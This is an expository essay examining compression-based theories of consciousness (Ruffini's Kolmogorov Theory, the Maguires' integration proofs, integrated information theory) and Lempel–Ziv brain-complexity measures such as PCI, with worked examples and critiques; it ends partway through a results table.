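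Imagine photographing a jointed robot cat with a fixed camera. Each photograph has a million pixels, but the cat's position and the angles of its joints settle what every pixel shows. Suppose 20 settings of 10 bits each are enough. At 8 bits per pixel, a thousand photographs take up 8 billion bits. The settings for all of them take up 200,000 bits, to which we must add one program that contains the shape of the cat and the workings of the camera. Ruffini and colleagues write such a model as

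I(θ) = γ(θ) · I₀,

where θ stands for the settings, I₀ is any reference picture of the cat, and γ(θ) is the transformation that turns the reference picture into the one with those settings.

Short programs can carry out these transformations because large transformations can be built from small ones. A program can turn the cat by 90 degrees by repeating a one-degree turn 90 times, and it can place a claw by applying the turns of the shoulder, elbow and wrist in order. A Lie group is a smooth family of transformations that can be combined and undone. Ruffini and colleagues use a looser version, in which each transformation need only work for part of the range. They also require that some transformation leads from any cat picture to any other, so no particular cat serves as the original. The concept "cat" is then whatever all the transformations leave unchanged.

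The robot is a convenient example because an engineer can list its joints. Nobody has a similar list for kittens, cartoon cats and cats seen through frosted glass. Ruffini and colleagues suggest that the principle may extend to more realistic images, but they assume that a few settings are enough to describe such images.

Their main result concerns a network that watches a world of this kind, such as a moving hand. Let x be the activity of the network and w the strengths of its connections. Let p(x) be the part of the activity that has to match the image. Then

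dx/dt = F(x, w, I(θ)) and p(x) ≈ I(θ).

The equation on the left describes how the network's activity changes over time, and the condition on the right requires the network to track the image. While the hand is still, the image is constant, so the matching part of the activity must be constant too. This must hold for every position of the hand, with the same connections. Ruffini and colleagues conclude that the network's equations need a symmetry that corresponds to the hand's. If a transformation turns the hand, a corresponding transformation must change one possible history of the network into another.

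An agent that tracks a simple world has to mirror that world's symmetries. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that simple rules generate the data and that the agent succeeds in tracking them. It also covers only still or slowly changing images.

The result may constrain a brain less than it seems to. Ruffini and colleagues give figures of about a million fibres in the optic nerve and about 16 billion neurons in the cortex. If each neuron contributes one quantity to x, matching a still image fixes at most a million of these quantities. This condition alone would leave more than 99.99 per cent of them free to vary. They propose further conditions at higher levels of description, such as "it's furry" and "it's a cat", which would reduce this freedom.

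None of this mathematics refers to experience. It applies equally to brains and to artificial networks, as intended, so a network that tracked a hand without feeling anything would satisfy every equation. The theory connects the mathematics to experience through a separate hypothesis, that an agent "has (or at least reports)" structured experience that mirrors its models. The words in brackets matter because a theory of why agents report structured experience would be a theory of behaviour, and Chalmers counts explaining reports among the easy problems.

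### Does a good regulator need a model?

KT also needs a reason why agents should have models. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Critics objected that the definitions of "good" and "model" were loose, and that the proof did not clearly establish the claim in the title. Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) offers a new version of the theorem based on Kolmogorov complexity.

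Ruffini's example is a house with a thermostat. Let W be the world (the house, its heating and the weather) and let R be the regulator (the thermostat). With the thermostat off, the indoor temperature follows the weather, and a record of it is complex. With the thermostat on, the temperature stays in a narrow band and the record compresses well. The benefit of the regulator is the gap

Δ = K(record with R off) − K(record with R on).

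Ruffini uses "model" in a weak sense. R contains a model of W if knowing R makes the shortest description of W shorter, and the number of bits saved is their mutual algorithmic information,

M(W:R) = K(W) − K(W|R),

where K(W|R) is the length of the shortest description of W for someone who already has R. The thermostat does not have to contain a miniature copy of the house.

The theorem uses Solomonoff's idea that short programs are more probable. It states that, given the record with the regulator on, the probability that a particular W and R produced it is at most

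C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. If Δ is 600 bits and the world and regulator share 590, the limit is C divided by 1,024. Ruffini concludes that when Δ is large, the regulator very probably shares a lot of information with the world. His website puts it more strongly: "the agent must contain a model".

The bound is correct, but it doesn't support this conclusion. Suppose a clamp holds down the mute button on a radio that plays static. A record of the sound might take a million bits without the clamp and almost none with it, so Δ is about a million. A full description of the clamp might take 100 bits, so the clamp can share at most about 100 bits of information with the radio. The theorem therefore makes this combination of radio and clamp extremely improbable, even though it is easy to set up.

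This happens because the probability depends only on the record with the regulator on, as Ruffini himself points out. Someone who hears only silence has good reason to doubt that a radio full of static is behind it, but they would have the same reason if the regulator contained a complete model of the radio. The probability is at most a constant times 2^(−Δ) for every regulator, however much information it shares with the world, because a description of the pair has to include the complicated world. Once we know that the static was there, its improbability is no evidence that the clamp contains a model of it.

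Regulators that do difficult jobs probably need to know a good deal about their world, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Ruffini also shows that a good regulator behaves as if its objective were to make the record simple, and that we can describe it as having a planner. He concedes that the planner's existence is tautological, since any deterministic rule for choosing actions counts as one. The clamp also has an objective and a planner in this "as if" sense. Ruffini is willing to call a thermostat an agent, but the theorem doesn't make it likely that a thermostat or a clamp feels anything.

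### Does the axiom answer the charge?

KT's claims about experience must therefore come from its axiom and its central hypothesis. In *Kolmogorov Theory*, a set of slides for a talk, Ruffini, Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2024) say that they assume experience exists and warn that KT "does not address the hard problem".

KT's axiom that there is consciousness does not beg the question, because the theory is not meant to derive the existence of experience from compression. Apart from philosophers who think that experience is an illusion, almost everybody accepts the axiom, including people who think that compression has nothing to do with consciousness.

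The axiom establishes very little, however. If I know that I am conscious, I still don't know what else is, or why my experience has the structure it has. The central hypothesis has to explain both, and Ruffini does not beg the question by stating it as a hypothesis and proposing to test it.

For people, the hypothesis is quite modest. We already know that they have experience, and KT adds that the structure of that experience follows the structure of their models. In the 2024 paper, Ruffini and colleagues propose testing this by asking people how similar various emotions feel and checking whether the pattern of similarities matches the geometry of their brain activity. A good match would be evidence for KT, but not strong evidence, because any theory on which experience depends on how the brain represents things would also predict it. KT also predicts that a brain running simple models can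 produce complex-looking signals. Ruffini's annotated bibliography, *Kolmogorov Theory References (with Abstract Summaries)*, lists a 2022 paper on the "unfolding argument", which questions whether theories of this kind can be tested.

KT makes much stronger claims about other systems. According to the 2024 slides, "all agents enjoy structured experience with pleasure/pain". If someone doubts that a thermostat enjoys anything, the axiom gives them no reason to change their mind, and the hypothesis merely asserts that it does.

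In a December 2025 talk, Ruffini offers an answer by making the axiom much stronger. He now takes experience to be "ontologically primitive", a basic part of reality that nothing else explains. He thinks reality has a single base with an experiential side and a mathematical side, and that agents are patterns that give this experience a structure and a point of view. If this is true, nobody needs to explain how an agent comes to have experience, because the experience was there before the agent.

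But someone who doubts that thermostats feel anything is unlikely to grant that experience is everywhere, so the stronger axiom does beg the question when used against that doubt. It may still be defensible on other grounds, and many philosophers have defended similar views. It also leaves compression with less to explain, since compression would organise experience but not produce it. And it is hard to reconcile with Ruffini's website, which describes the central hypothesis as "not a metaphysical claim about consciousness in general".

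### When a prediction comes true

Some of Ruffini's statements go beyond how experience is organised. The 2025 paper on symmetry says that the "presence of qualia" of structured experience in agents emerges from successfully comparing the model's data with the world's. The 2024 paper on depression says that successful comparison "generates the qualia".

A cautious reader could take these sentences to be about presence in Ruffini's sense, the feeling of being in a real place. The comparator would then explain why a virtual-reality headset feels convincing when the picture moves exactly with the wearer's head and unconvincing when it lags. This is a plausible idea about one feature of experience, but it assumes that the wearer has experiences.

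Taken literally, though, the sentences mean that a successful comparison produces felt qualities, which brings back the hard problem that the slides set aside. A packing machine in a factory may predict that each bag of rice will weigh 500 grams, weigh it, and find that the prediction was right. A defender of the claim needs to explain either why this comparison produces a felt quality or what the brain's comparisons add. Ruffini could answer that the machine has no planner and a very poor model, but then successful comparison does not produce qualia, or at least not by itself.

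The literal reading also handles some ordinary experiences badly. Dreams can be vivid although the dreamer's models have very little data from the world to match. A loud bang in the night is vivid although the brain's prediction has just failed. Ruffini could say that the brain quickly finds a model of the bang, and that the experience comes from this second comparison. His account of dreams supports the cautious reading, since he says that dreams have high structure and reduced presence, and does not say that they lack qualia.

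So the charge does not apply to the cautious version of KT, but it does apply to the literal one if its defenders use it to decide which systems are conscious. A working paper by Ruffini's group on the Kolmogorov Theory site makes a similar complaint about a view that treats animal-like architecture as necessary for consciousness, calling this "a definitional move, not an empirical one". But the paper associates structured experience with a system that models its world, evaluates what may happen and acts. Unless there is independent evidence that such organisation brings experience with it, this is also a definitional move.

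### Necessary, sufficient or neither

The philosopher Wanja Wiese discussed KT while criticising a related proposal by Ryota Kanai and colleagues. In 2019, they suggested that consciousness depends on "information generation", which means storing information in compressed form and later using it to construct a detailed representation. They were prepared to accept that any system that does this is conscious. In *The science of consciousness does not need another theory*, Wiese (2020) replied that information generation is probably necessary for most conscious experience, but not sufficient.

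Wiese draws on KT to explain how decompression can generate information. A brain that intends to lift a cup uses a model of the arm and the situation to predict what it will feel. The prediction contains information that was not in the intention alone, whereas unpacking a zip file gives back only what was in the file. In KT's terms, a short program generates seemingly complex data.

Wiese also uses Ruffini's idea of structure to limit the claim, arguing that only structured experience requires information generation. Most waking experience is structured, with objects, places, a before and after, and someone to whom it all appears. But there may also be minimal phenomenal experience, which has none of these and may occur in some episodes of dreamless sleep. If it exists, compressive models are not necessary for every kind of consciousness. This is compatible with KT, since Ruffini allows for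 experience without structure, but not with the Maguires' compression conjecture.

Wiese gives several reasons to reject the claim that information generation is sufficient for consciousness. Some experiments suggest that people can hold information in working memory without being conscious of it, though researchers still dispute this. Wiese also argues that "consciousness is information generation" is almost empty unless it is made more specific. For example, a variational autoencoder (a neural network that learns to compress data and generate more of the same kind) cannot act at all, and Wiese thinks this alone may be enough to deny that it is conscious.

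Wiese directed these objections at Kanai and colleagues. The one about autoencoders does not apply to KT, which requires an agent to have an objective and a planner as well as a model. Wiese compares information generation to having a colour and more specific versions of it to being blue, and he allows that some specific version might be sufficient for consciousness. KT is one candidate, but to show that it is the right one, Ruffini would need evidence that adding goals and planning to a compressive model is what makes a system feel something.

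## Is integrating information the same as compressing it?

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it works as a whole and not as a collection of separate parts. It does not require the system to have goals, plans or a model of the world. Maguire and colleagues think that IIT and the compression theories, though they look like rivals, are "in essence, saying the same thing". They support the link with a mathematical proof, and use a second proof to argue that no computer program could model a unified consciousness.

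### A photodiode, a camera and an electronic nose

Tononi begins with a photodiode, a light sensor with only two states. It registers whether a screen in front of it is light or dark, and a person watching the same screen might also say "light" or "dark". When the photodiode registers dark, it rules out one alternative, which is one bit of information. The person's experience of darkness also rules out every shape, colour and scene that the screen could have shown. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the photodiode does have an experience under IIT, but a negligible one.

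Maguire and colleagues give a similar example set in a candle factory, where an electronic nose that only has to distinguish lemon from lavender produces one bit of information. A person who recognises lemon picks it out from about 10,000 smells, which gives log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits.

If the amount of information were all that mattered, cameras would be far more conscious than people. A camera with a million photodiodes, each either on or off, can register 2^1,000,000 pictures, so each picture carries up to a million bits. Tononi replies that the photodiodes do not affect one another. If somebody sawed the sensor into a million pieces, each piece would respond exactly as before. The picture is informative to whoever looks at it, but the camera makes no use of it as a whole. Similarly, an electronic nose with a database of a million smells would respond to lemon the same way if somebody deleted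 the other 999,999 entries.

### What Φ measures

Two pairs of lights give a simplified picture of integration. In the first pair, each light copies the state the other had a moment before. The current state of both lights is enough to predict the next state of both, which is two bits of information. But the state of one light alone doesn't help predict that light's next state, which depends on the other light. The whole therefore specifies two bits about its own future, while each part specifies none about its own. In the second pair, each light keeps its own state. The whole again specifies two bits, but each part now specifies one bit about itself, so the whole adds nothing to the parts.

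IIT's formulas are more elaborate. *Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) describes the current version, IIT 4.0. To apply it, a researcher would start with a set of units, such as neurons, in a particular state, and a table of the probabilities of each next state. They would then calculate how much the current state specifies about the set's previous and next states, and how much of this would be lost if the set were divided at its weakest point. This loss is the set's integrated information, written φ. According to IIT, among overlapping sets, only the one with the highest φ supports an experience.

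The next step is to work out which causes and effects each subset of the winning set specifies within that set, and find where these overlap. Φ is the sum of the integrated information in the resulting structure. Tononi takes Φ to be the quantity of consciousness, and the form of the structure to be what the experience is like. The structure can grow very quickly as units are added. Three on-off units allow at most 7 sets of causes and effects and 127 overlaps between them. For ten units, the maximum number of overlaps has more than 300 digits.

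In the photodiode example, information was about the light on the screen, which is outside the system. In IIT 4.0, it is about the system's own past and future, and Tononi calls it cause-effect power. A dreamer with closed eyes can therefore have as high a Φ as someone watching a film. Tononi bases the theory's requirements on properties he considers self-evident in every experience, such as its unity.

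Nobody has calculated Φ for a brain. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain that its formulas require the probability of the next state given the present state alone. At the levels of detail that scientists use to model brains, the next state also depends on earlier states, so Φ has no definite value. Any proof that integration equals compression must therefore replace Φ with a simpler measure.

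### Two bits and a gate

The simpler measure is synergy, which is the information that several sources give together but not separately. Its standard example is the exclusive-or gate (XOR), which takes two bits and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match:

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that two fair coins set the inputs. Someone who learns that X₁ is 0 still has no idea about Y, because Y will be 0 or 1 depending on the other coin. The same goes for X₂. Someone who learns both inputs knows Y for certain. Writing I(X : Y) for the number of bits that X gives about Y, we have

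I(X₁, X₂ : Y) − I(X₁ : Y) − I(X₂ : Y) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

All the information about Y is synergy. In *Is Consciousness Computable?* (2014), Maguire and colleagues treat one input as a stimulus and the other as the brain's existing state, so Y is the brain state that results from combining them.

The gate also destroys information, since two bits go in and only one comes out. If Y is 1, the inputs could have been 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. Phil Maguire told *New Scientist* in May 2014 that a brain that integrated in this way "would have to be continuously haemorrhaging information" (article reposted by the blog *Physics & Math*, 2015). According to the 2014 paper, memories would also decay each time the brain retrieved them. Maguire and colleagues therefore look for a kind of integration that loses no information.

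But a brain can use XOR without losing information if it keeps a copy of X₁ next to Y. For example, if X₁ is 0 and Y is 1, then X₂ must have been 1, so both inputs can be recovered. Neurons commonly send the same signal to many others, so keeping a copy would not be difficult. The argument from loss is a good objection to a brain built only from bare XOR gates, but it does not show that integration and memory conflict.

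### When synergy equals redundancy

The 2014 paper divides the information that two inputs x₁ and x₂ give about an output y into four parts. R is redundant information, which either input would give alone. U₁ and U₂ are the parts that only x₁ or only x₂ gives. S is synergy. These parts have to add up as follows:

R + U₁ = I(x₁ : y)

R + U₂ = I(x₂ : y)

R + U₁ + U₂ + S = I(x₁, x₂ : y)

Subtracting the first two lines from the third leaves

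S − R = I(x₁, x₂ : y) − I(x₁ : y) − I(x₂ : y).

Now suppose that the process is lossless, so that y contains all the information in each input and in the pair. Measured by the length of the shortest program, this gives

S − R = K(x₁, x₂) − K(x₁) − K(x₂) = −I(x₁ : x₂).

If the inputs are independent, they share no information. The right-hand side is then zero and S equals R.

The algebra is right, apart from some small terms, but it proves that synergy equals *redundancy*. The paper connects this result to compression only by describing R as the amount of compression that y achieves. Repetition does allow compression, but the equality holds only for independent inputs. These have nothing in common, so compressing them jointly saves no more space than compressing them separately.

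In the drummer example, the sights and sounds fit into one joint record of about 1,000 bits. Each input alone gives 1,000 bits about that record, and the two together also give 1,000. None of the four parts can be negative, so R must be 1,000 and S must be 0. The compression is excellent, but there is no synergy. In general, S = R − I(x₁ : x₂), so the more the senses have in common, the further synergy falls below redundancy.

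Synergy also cannot distinguish a lossless process that mixes its inputs from one that just places them side by side. The pair (X₁, X₂) seems to place the inputs side by side, while the pair (X₁, Y), where Y is the XOR of the two inputs, seems to mix them. Yet either pair can be computed from the other, so they contain the same information, and the four parts are the same for both.

Maguire and his coauthors ran into a version of this. They tried to define synergy directly through the lengths of programs, then tested the definition on a process that only joins two strings end to end. Let each string be 500 random bits. Someone who has either half needs 500 more bits to produce the whole, while someone who has both needs almost none. A single program that works with *either* half also needs 500 bits, because it can store the XOR of the two halves and use it to turn one half into the other.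 The definition gives 500 + 500 − 0 − 500, so merely joining the strings gets a synergy of 500 bits. Maguire and his coauthors call this result anomalous and move to a different measure, but any measure that uses only the lengths of programs will have a similar problem, because it has to treat two outputs almost alike if a short program can translate one into the other.

### The damaged file

In their 2014 and 2016 papers, Maguire and colleagues also argue for the link with an example that needs no algebra. If one bit of an ordinary text file is lost, the rest is still readable. But if a program has compressed the file as far as possible and the first bit is lost, there are two candidates for the original, one for each value of the missing bit, and both make equal sense. A wrong guess makes everything that follows wrong. Maguire and colleagues conclude that each bit of a fully compressed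 file depends on every other bit, and that the whole is therefore more than the sum of its parts.

This describes many compressed files well, because decompression programs often use the early part of a file to interpret the rest. But a file can be as short as possible without fitting this description. Nobody can shorten a record of a million coin flips, yet its bits are as independent as the pixels of a photograph, so an error in one flip leaves the rest correct.

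Bits can also depend on one another without any shortening. Standard encryption methods scramble text in blocks, so one altered bit in the encrypted file can garble a whole block on decryption, even though the file is about as long as the original. A damaged file becomes unreadable because of how the code mixes its bits, which is separate from how much space it saves.

### Edit difficulty

Maguire and colleagues introduce the measure they finally adopt with a thought experiment about a neurosurgeon. A woman has just smelled lemon, and the surgeon wants to change her memory of the smell to lavender without disturbing anything else. Making this change in the electronic nose would only require correcting one database entry. In the woman's brain, the smell has affected and mixed with many other memories, so it isn't stored in any single place.

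To make this exact, let z be a stimulus and f(z) the form in which the system stores it. The function f must be lossless, so that different stimuli always have different stored forms. The edit difficulty of f at z is

ed(z) = min { K(f(z) | f(z′)) / K(f(z)) : z′ ≠ z and K(z | z′) ≤ log |z| }.

Here z′ is a stimulus similar to z, meaning that a very short program can produce z from it. The denominator is the number of bits needed to describe the stored memory from scratch, and the numerator is the number needed given the stored form of z′. The formula takes the smallest such fraction.

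Suppose a camera stores a picture as 1,000 random bits, and someone changes one of them. Recovering the original from the altered file only requires knowing which bit changed, and that takes about 10 bits to specify. The edit difficulty is therefore at most 10/1,000, or 0.01. If a system stored two similar pictures in completely unrelated forms, the altered version would not help recover the original, and the edit difficulty would be close to 1. Maguire and colleagues call a function integrating if its edit difficulty stays at or above a fixed amount greater than zero for every stimulus.

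Their theorem is that no computable function is integrating. The proof is easiest to follow in the form that the 2014 paper uses:

1. Suppose that a program P computes a lossless function f whose edit difficulty is always at least 0.1.
2. Take a long random string v, and let u be the same string with its first bit flipped.
3. Someone who has f(u) can run P on every possible string in turn until the output is f(u). Because f is lossless, only u gives this output, so the search finds u.
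4. They can then flip the first bit of u to get v, and run P on v to get f(v).
5. These instructions, including P, have some fixed length of a bits, however long v is.
6. But f(v) takes at least about as many bits to describe as v, because anyone who has f(v) can recover v. So the edit difficulty at v is at most a divided by a number that grows without limit.
7. Once v is long enough, this fraction is below 0.1, which contradicts the first step.

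If P and the rest of the instructions take 10,000 bits to write out and v has a million random bits, the edit difficulty falls to about 0.01. The 2016 version also covers programs that never finish on some inputs. It chooses the partner of u from a list of the inputs on which the program finishes, instead of flipping a bit. Both proofs are correct apart from details that are easy to repair.

### A search that nobody could finish

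Step 3 of the proof runs through every possible string. For a 1,000-bit stimulus there are 2^1,000 of these, or about 10^301, and no computer could get through them in the lifetime of the universe. The proof can ignore this because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time. The measure therefore leaves out the time and effort that make up almost all of a surgeon's difficulty.

This proof would no longer work if the definition counted running time. Cryptography relies on computable functions that are quick to run in one direction but that nobody knows how to reverse in a reasonable time. These functions also contradict Maguire and colleagues' remark about their theorem that once we understand the mechanism that combines information "we gain the ability to reverse that process". Cryptographers publish the full mechanism of their codes and still expect nobody to reverse them without the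 key.

Leaving out time also breaks the connection with compression. Maguire and colleagues claim that the more a memory is compressed, the harder it is to edit. Suppose an ideal compressor reduces the Wikipedia text from their intelligence test to 12 megabytes, or 96 million bits, and somebody then changes the first letter of the text and compresses the result in the same way. To get from this version to the compressed original, one can decompress it, change the letter back and search for the shortest program that prints the corrected text. If the length of that program is known, which takes only 27 bits to specify, one can run all programs of that length side by side until one of them prints the text. The instructions for all this might take a few thousand bits. Out of 96 million, that is an edit difficulty of less than 0.0001, so by their measure the perfectly compressed text is about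 as easy to edit as a photograph.

A function that scored highly on every input could be an endless codebook that gives each stimulus its own random code, with no rule connecting one code to another. The memories of a lemon smell and a slightly stronger one would then have nothing in common. Compression works by finding what such stimuli have in common, so this kind of integration is close to the opposite of compression.

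### Does the theorem apply to a brain?

The 2016 theorem covers only functions that give an answer for infinitely many inputs. A person meets a finite number of stimuli in a lifetime, and a program can compute any function with finitely many inputs by looking up the answers in a table. So the theorem cannot show that a brain does anything uncomputable.

The inequality behind the theorem also holds for finite systems. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could describe how a brain turns its present state and a stimulus into its next state, the process is lossless, and the next state takes a trillion bits to describe. The edit difficulty would then be at most one in a hundred million. Brains would hardly integrate information in the sense of the definition, but operating on memories would be no easier, and there is no reason to think anyone would be less conscious.

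The 2014 paper argues that we must give up either the idea that consciousness is genuinely unified or the idea that a computer can model the brain. We could instead reject the paper's definition of integration. Someone can believe that they see the left and right halves of a room in one experience without believing that their memories have a high edit difficulty when unlimited searching is allowed.

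Maguire and colleagues come close to this themselves. In their 2014 paper, they deny that the brain needs magic and explain that the irreversibility is "observer-centric, as opposed to absolute", meaning that it depends on the limits of whoever is trying to take the system apart. This is a sensible claim about brains, but it differs from the theorem, which concerns what no program could do in any amount of time. Nobody can unscramble an egg in practice, yet we have no reason to think that the laws governing the scrambling are uncomputable. The argument from the theorem to the brain depends on treating practical difficulty and uncomputability as the same thing.

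### Is human memory lossless?

Other critics questioned the assumption that the brain keeps everything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told *New Scientist* that the brain's physical and informational components turn over continually, and that few neuroscientists would claim that conscious contents need lossless memory. Commenters in the online discussion *Sentient robots not possible according to math proof* made the related point that recalling a memory often changes it. One of them found it ironic to defend human uniqueness by crediting people with the perfect memory usually associated with machines.

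Seth's objection is strong because both theorems assume losslessness. Step 3 of the proof relies on only one string matching the stored form, which fails if the brain stores two different experiences identically. If memory is lossy, then, the theorem as stated does not apply. Brains could still integrate information, but this argument would give no reason to think they do so uncomputably.

In the same article, Phil Maguire conceded that the proof would not hold up if the brain's integration is reversible, and said that a very clever algorithm might still be able to break down people's memories and edit them. Strictly, the proof would survive, since it is about functions and not brains, but the premise that brains integrate information in the proof's sense would fail.

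The evidence on this is mixed. Maguire and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which researchers used light to manipulate cells in the hippocampus of mice, making the mice freeze with fear in a place where they had never received a shock. In a 2014 experiment, a drug given to mice while they recalled an old fear weakened that fear. Both experiments edited memories, but crudely. Maguire and colleagues ask whether anyone could make you believe that your toothbrush is green and not blue without affecting anything else you know. Nobody can do that yet, and whether it will ever be possible depends on how memories are laid out in the brain, which the theorem does not cover.

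Maguire and colleagues also accept that the brain's inputs and outputs are not integrated. Researchers have used electrodes in a cat's thalamus, an early stage of vision, to reconstruct watchable films of what the cat saw. Maguire and colleagues propose that integration happens somewhere between perception and action, an idea they call "scramble-in, scramble-out". This makes their proposal harder to test, because any part of the brain that scientists manage to decode can be classed as outside the integrated stage.

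Other compression theorists do not have to accept that consciousness is uncomputable either. In *Computation & Consciousness*, Ruffini assumes as background to his theory that a universal computer can simulate every physical system, "from a neuron to a galaxy". Every compression program ever run is computable, so if consciousness is practical compression, there is no special reason to expect it to be uncomputable.

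### The same function on different machines

The two pairs of lights from earlier show how compression and Φ differ. At each step, the lights that copy each other hold the same two bits as the lights that copy themselves, but in the opposite order. The two results carry the same information, and neither pair has compressed anything. Yet the simplified measure of integration is two bits for the lights that copy each other and zero for the lights that copy themselves. A measure of integration in Tononi's sense must depend on which physical part affects which, and Kolmogorov complexity does not.

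Two machines that turn the same texts into the same short files compress equally well, but their Φ can be very different if their circuits differ. Tononi and Boly write that present-day computers, even if they were functionally equivalent to us, "would not be phenomenally equivalent". According to Cerullo's *The Problem with Phi* (2015), Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch have claimed that an electronic device with the brain's connections and dynamics would be conscious, while an equally capable emulation of a brain on an ordinary digital computer would not. But if consciousness is compression, as the Maguires proposed in 2010, two machines that carry out the same compression must be equally conscious. Tononi's theory and the Maguires' therefore have opposite implications for such a pair of machines, so they are not equivalent.

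Maguire and colleagues miss this because they read IIT as a theory about how people attribute consciousness to systems that are hard to take apart, which was their own view in 2016. In Tononi's theory, an experience exists for the system itself, whether or not anyone observes it. Barrett and colleagues also stress that IIT is non-computational, meaning that a researcher may use an algorithm to calculate Φ, but consciousness itself is not an algorithm.

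Tononi and Boly describe the physical units of a conscious system as a "compressed" summary of what exists, which a researcher has to unfold to find the full structure of causes and effects. In their theory, the experience corresponds to the unfolded structure, which is vastly larger than the summary. The Maguires instead identify the experience with the process of compression.

### Which theory is simpler?

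Maguire and colleagues report that Schmidhuber has criticised IIT for lacking elegance, and that he thinks it simpler and more general to see consciousness as emerging naturally from data compression during problem solving. They reply that the two approaches are equivalent for lossless processes, citing their 2014 result. This reply is weak because the result equates synergy with redundancy and does not involve the current Φ.

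The complaint has some force. To find the conscious part of a system, IIT requires comparing all possible sets of units, all ways of dividing them up and all time steps. Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has investigated how to do this for a real physical system. Schmidhuber's account needs a learning agent, a compressor and a symbol for the agent. But simplicity is a good reason to choose between theories only if they explain the same things. IIT is meant to determine, for any arrangement of matter, whether it has an experience and what that experience is like. Schmidhuber offers a condition for calling an agent conscious, but says much less about why red looks different from green.

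### Measuring integration with a compression program

A compression program might be a convenient way to estimate integration even if integration and compression are different. Virmani and Nagaraj (2016) proposed such a measure, Φ^C, in *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*. The version of Φ that was current at the time takes an enormous amount of calculation for large networks and varies with the state of the network, and they wanted to avoid both problems. In a network of three logic gates (OR, AND and XOR), they found that this version of Φ ranged from 0.25 to 1.917, depending on which gates were on.

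To calculate Φ^C, a researcher disturbs one node of the network at a time, first with a random sequence of 0s and 1s and then with a constant sequence. Each time, a compression program measures how hard it is to shorten the activity of the other nodes. A large difference between the two measurements means that the disturbance has spread through the network. The researcher adds up the differences for each disturbed node, and Φ^C is the largest total. The number of disturbances grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, so the method remains practical for larger networks.

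Virmani and Nagaraj compared Φ^C with the average of Φ over all states for every combination of AND, OR and XOR gates in fully connected networks of three, four and five nodes. The two measures ranked the networks similarly. Three XOR gates had a much higher average Φ (3.0) than three AND gates (0.277).

This is some evidence that Φ^C tracks Φ, but the test was easy. Virmani and Nagaraj also found that they could predict average Φ quite well from the number of gates and how unpredictable each gate's output is. With random inputs, the output of an XOR gate has one bit of entropy, and that of an AND or OR gate has about 0.81. A measure could get the ranking roughly right by responding to the gates alone, without detecting how integrated the network is. Barrett and colleagues note that other simple substitutes for Φ, applied to the same model systems, often move in different directions when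 the same setting changes. They recommend calling all of these measures proxies rather than approximations, because Φ has no definite value for real brains and so nobody can say how close the measures come to it.

Φ^C also does not show that a conscious network compresses anything. The researcher runs the compression program, and a network scores highly when its responses to random disturbance are hard to compress. The Maguires' theory is about how well a brain compresses its own data, which Φ^C does not test.

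## Do brain recordings show that consciousness goes with compression?

Researchers have run compression programs on brain recordings from people who were awake, asleep, anaesthetised or brain-injured, and the scores separate these groups well. The Maguires and Ruffini both appeal to this work. But conscious people score high because their recordings compress badly, which is awkward for the theory that consciousness is compression.

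### Lempel–Ziv complexity

Most of these studies use Lempel–Ziv complexity, which Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv proposed in 1976 as a practical relative of Kolmogorov complexity. They considered only programs that copy and paste, instead of every possible program. *Consciousness as a global property of brain dynamic activity* (2017) explains that the complexity of a sequence is the smallest number of steps such a program needs to produce it.

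Each step copies the longest stretch that has already appeared and then adds one new symbol. The copy may run on into symbols that the same step has just written. A regular string of 15 symbols needs three steps:

010101010101010 → 0 · 1 · 0101010101010

The first two steps write 0 and 1. The third goes back to the beginning and copies until the end, since every symbol matches the one two places before it. The score would still be 3 if the string were a million symbols long. An irregular string of the same length needs six steps:

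011010001011100 → 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 0101 · 1100

Here the third step copies the 1 and adds a 0, because 10 has not yet appeared. The fourth copies 10 and adds a 0, the fifth copies 010 and adds a 1, and the sixth copies 110 and adds a 0.

Longer strings usually need more steps, and strings with very few 1s need fewer, so researchers compare the score with that of a random string of the same length and the same proportion of 1s. *The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology* (2017), for example, divides each signal's score by the average score of 100 shuffled copies of that signal. A result near 1 means the signal compresses no better than a random one.

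### Sending a pulse into the cortex

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, wanted a measure that would work even for patients who cannot move or speak. They sent a magnetic pulse through the skull into the cortex, recorded the electrical response for 300 milliseconds with electrodes on the scalp, and averaged the responses to many pulses. From this they estimated where in the cortex activity stood out statistically from the background at each moment. They recorded the results in a table of 0s and 1s, with a row for each place and a column for each moment.

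The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is the Lempel–Ziv complexity of this table after a correction for its size and its proportion of 1s:

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H).

Here c is the number of copy steps, L is the number of cells in the table, and H is the average information per cell in bits. PCI is roughly c divided by the number of steps a random table would need, which is about L × H / log₂L. If a table has a million cells and 11 per cent of them are 1s, H is about 0.5 and a random table would need about 25,000 steps. A table that needs 13,750 steps has a PCI of 0.55, the average that Casali and colleagues found in people who were awake. One that needs 6,000 has a PCI of 0.24, the average in non-REM sleep, when dreams are less common.

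PCI can be low because the response stays near where the pulse hit, or because it spreads widely but every area does the same thing. One volunteer showed both during sleep. A pulse that had produced a varied response while the volunteer was awake (PCI 0.51) produced only a brief local one during sleep. A much stronger pulse set off a wave across much of the cortex, but many areas simply stayed active together for a few hundred milliseconds. The two sleep responses had PCIs of 0.21 and 0.23, so the amount of activity made little difference to PCI.

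Altogether, Casali and colleagues analysed 208 sessions from 52 people, of whom 20 had brain injuries:

| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Moderate propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep midazolam sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
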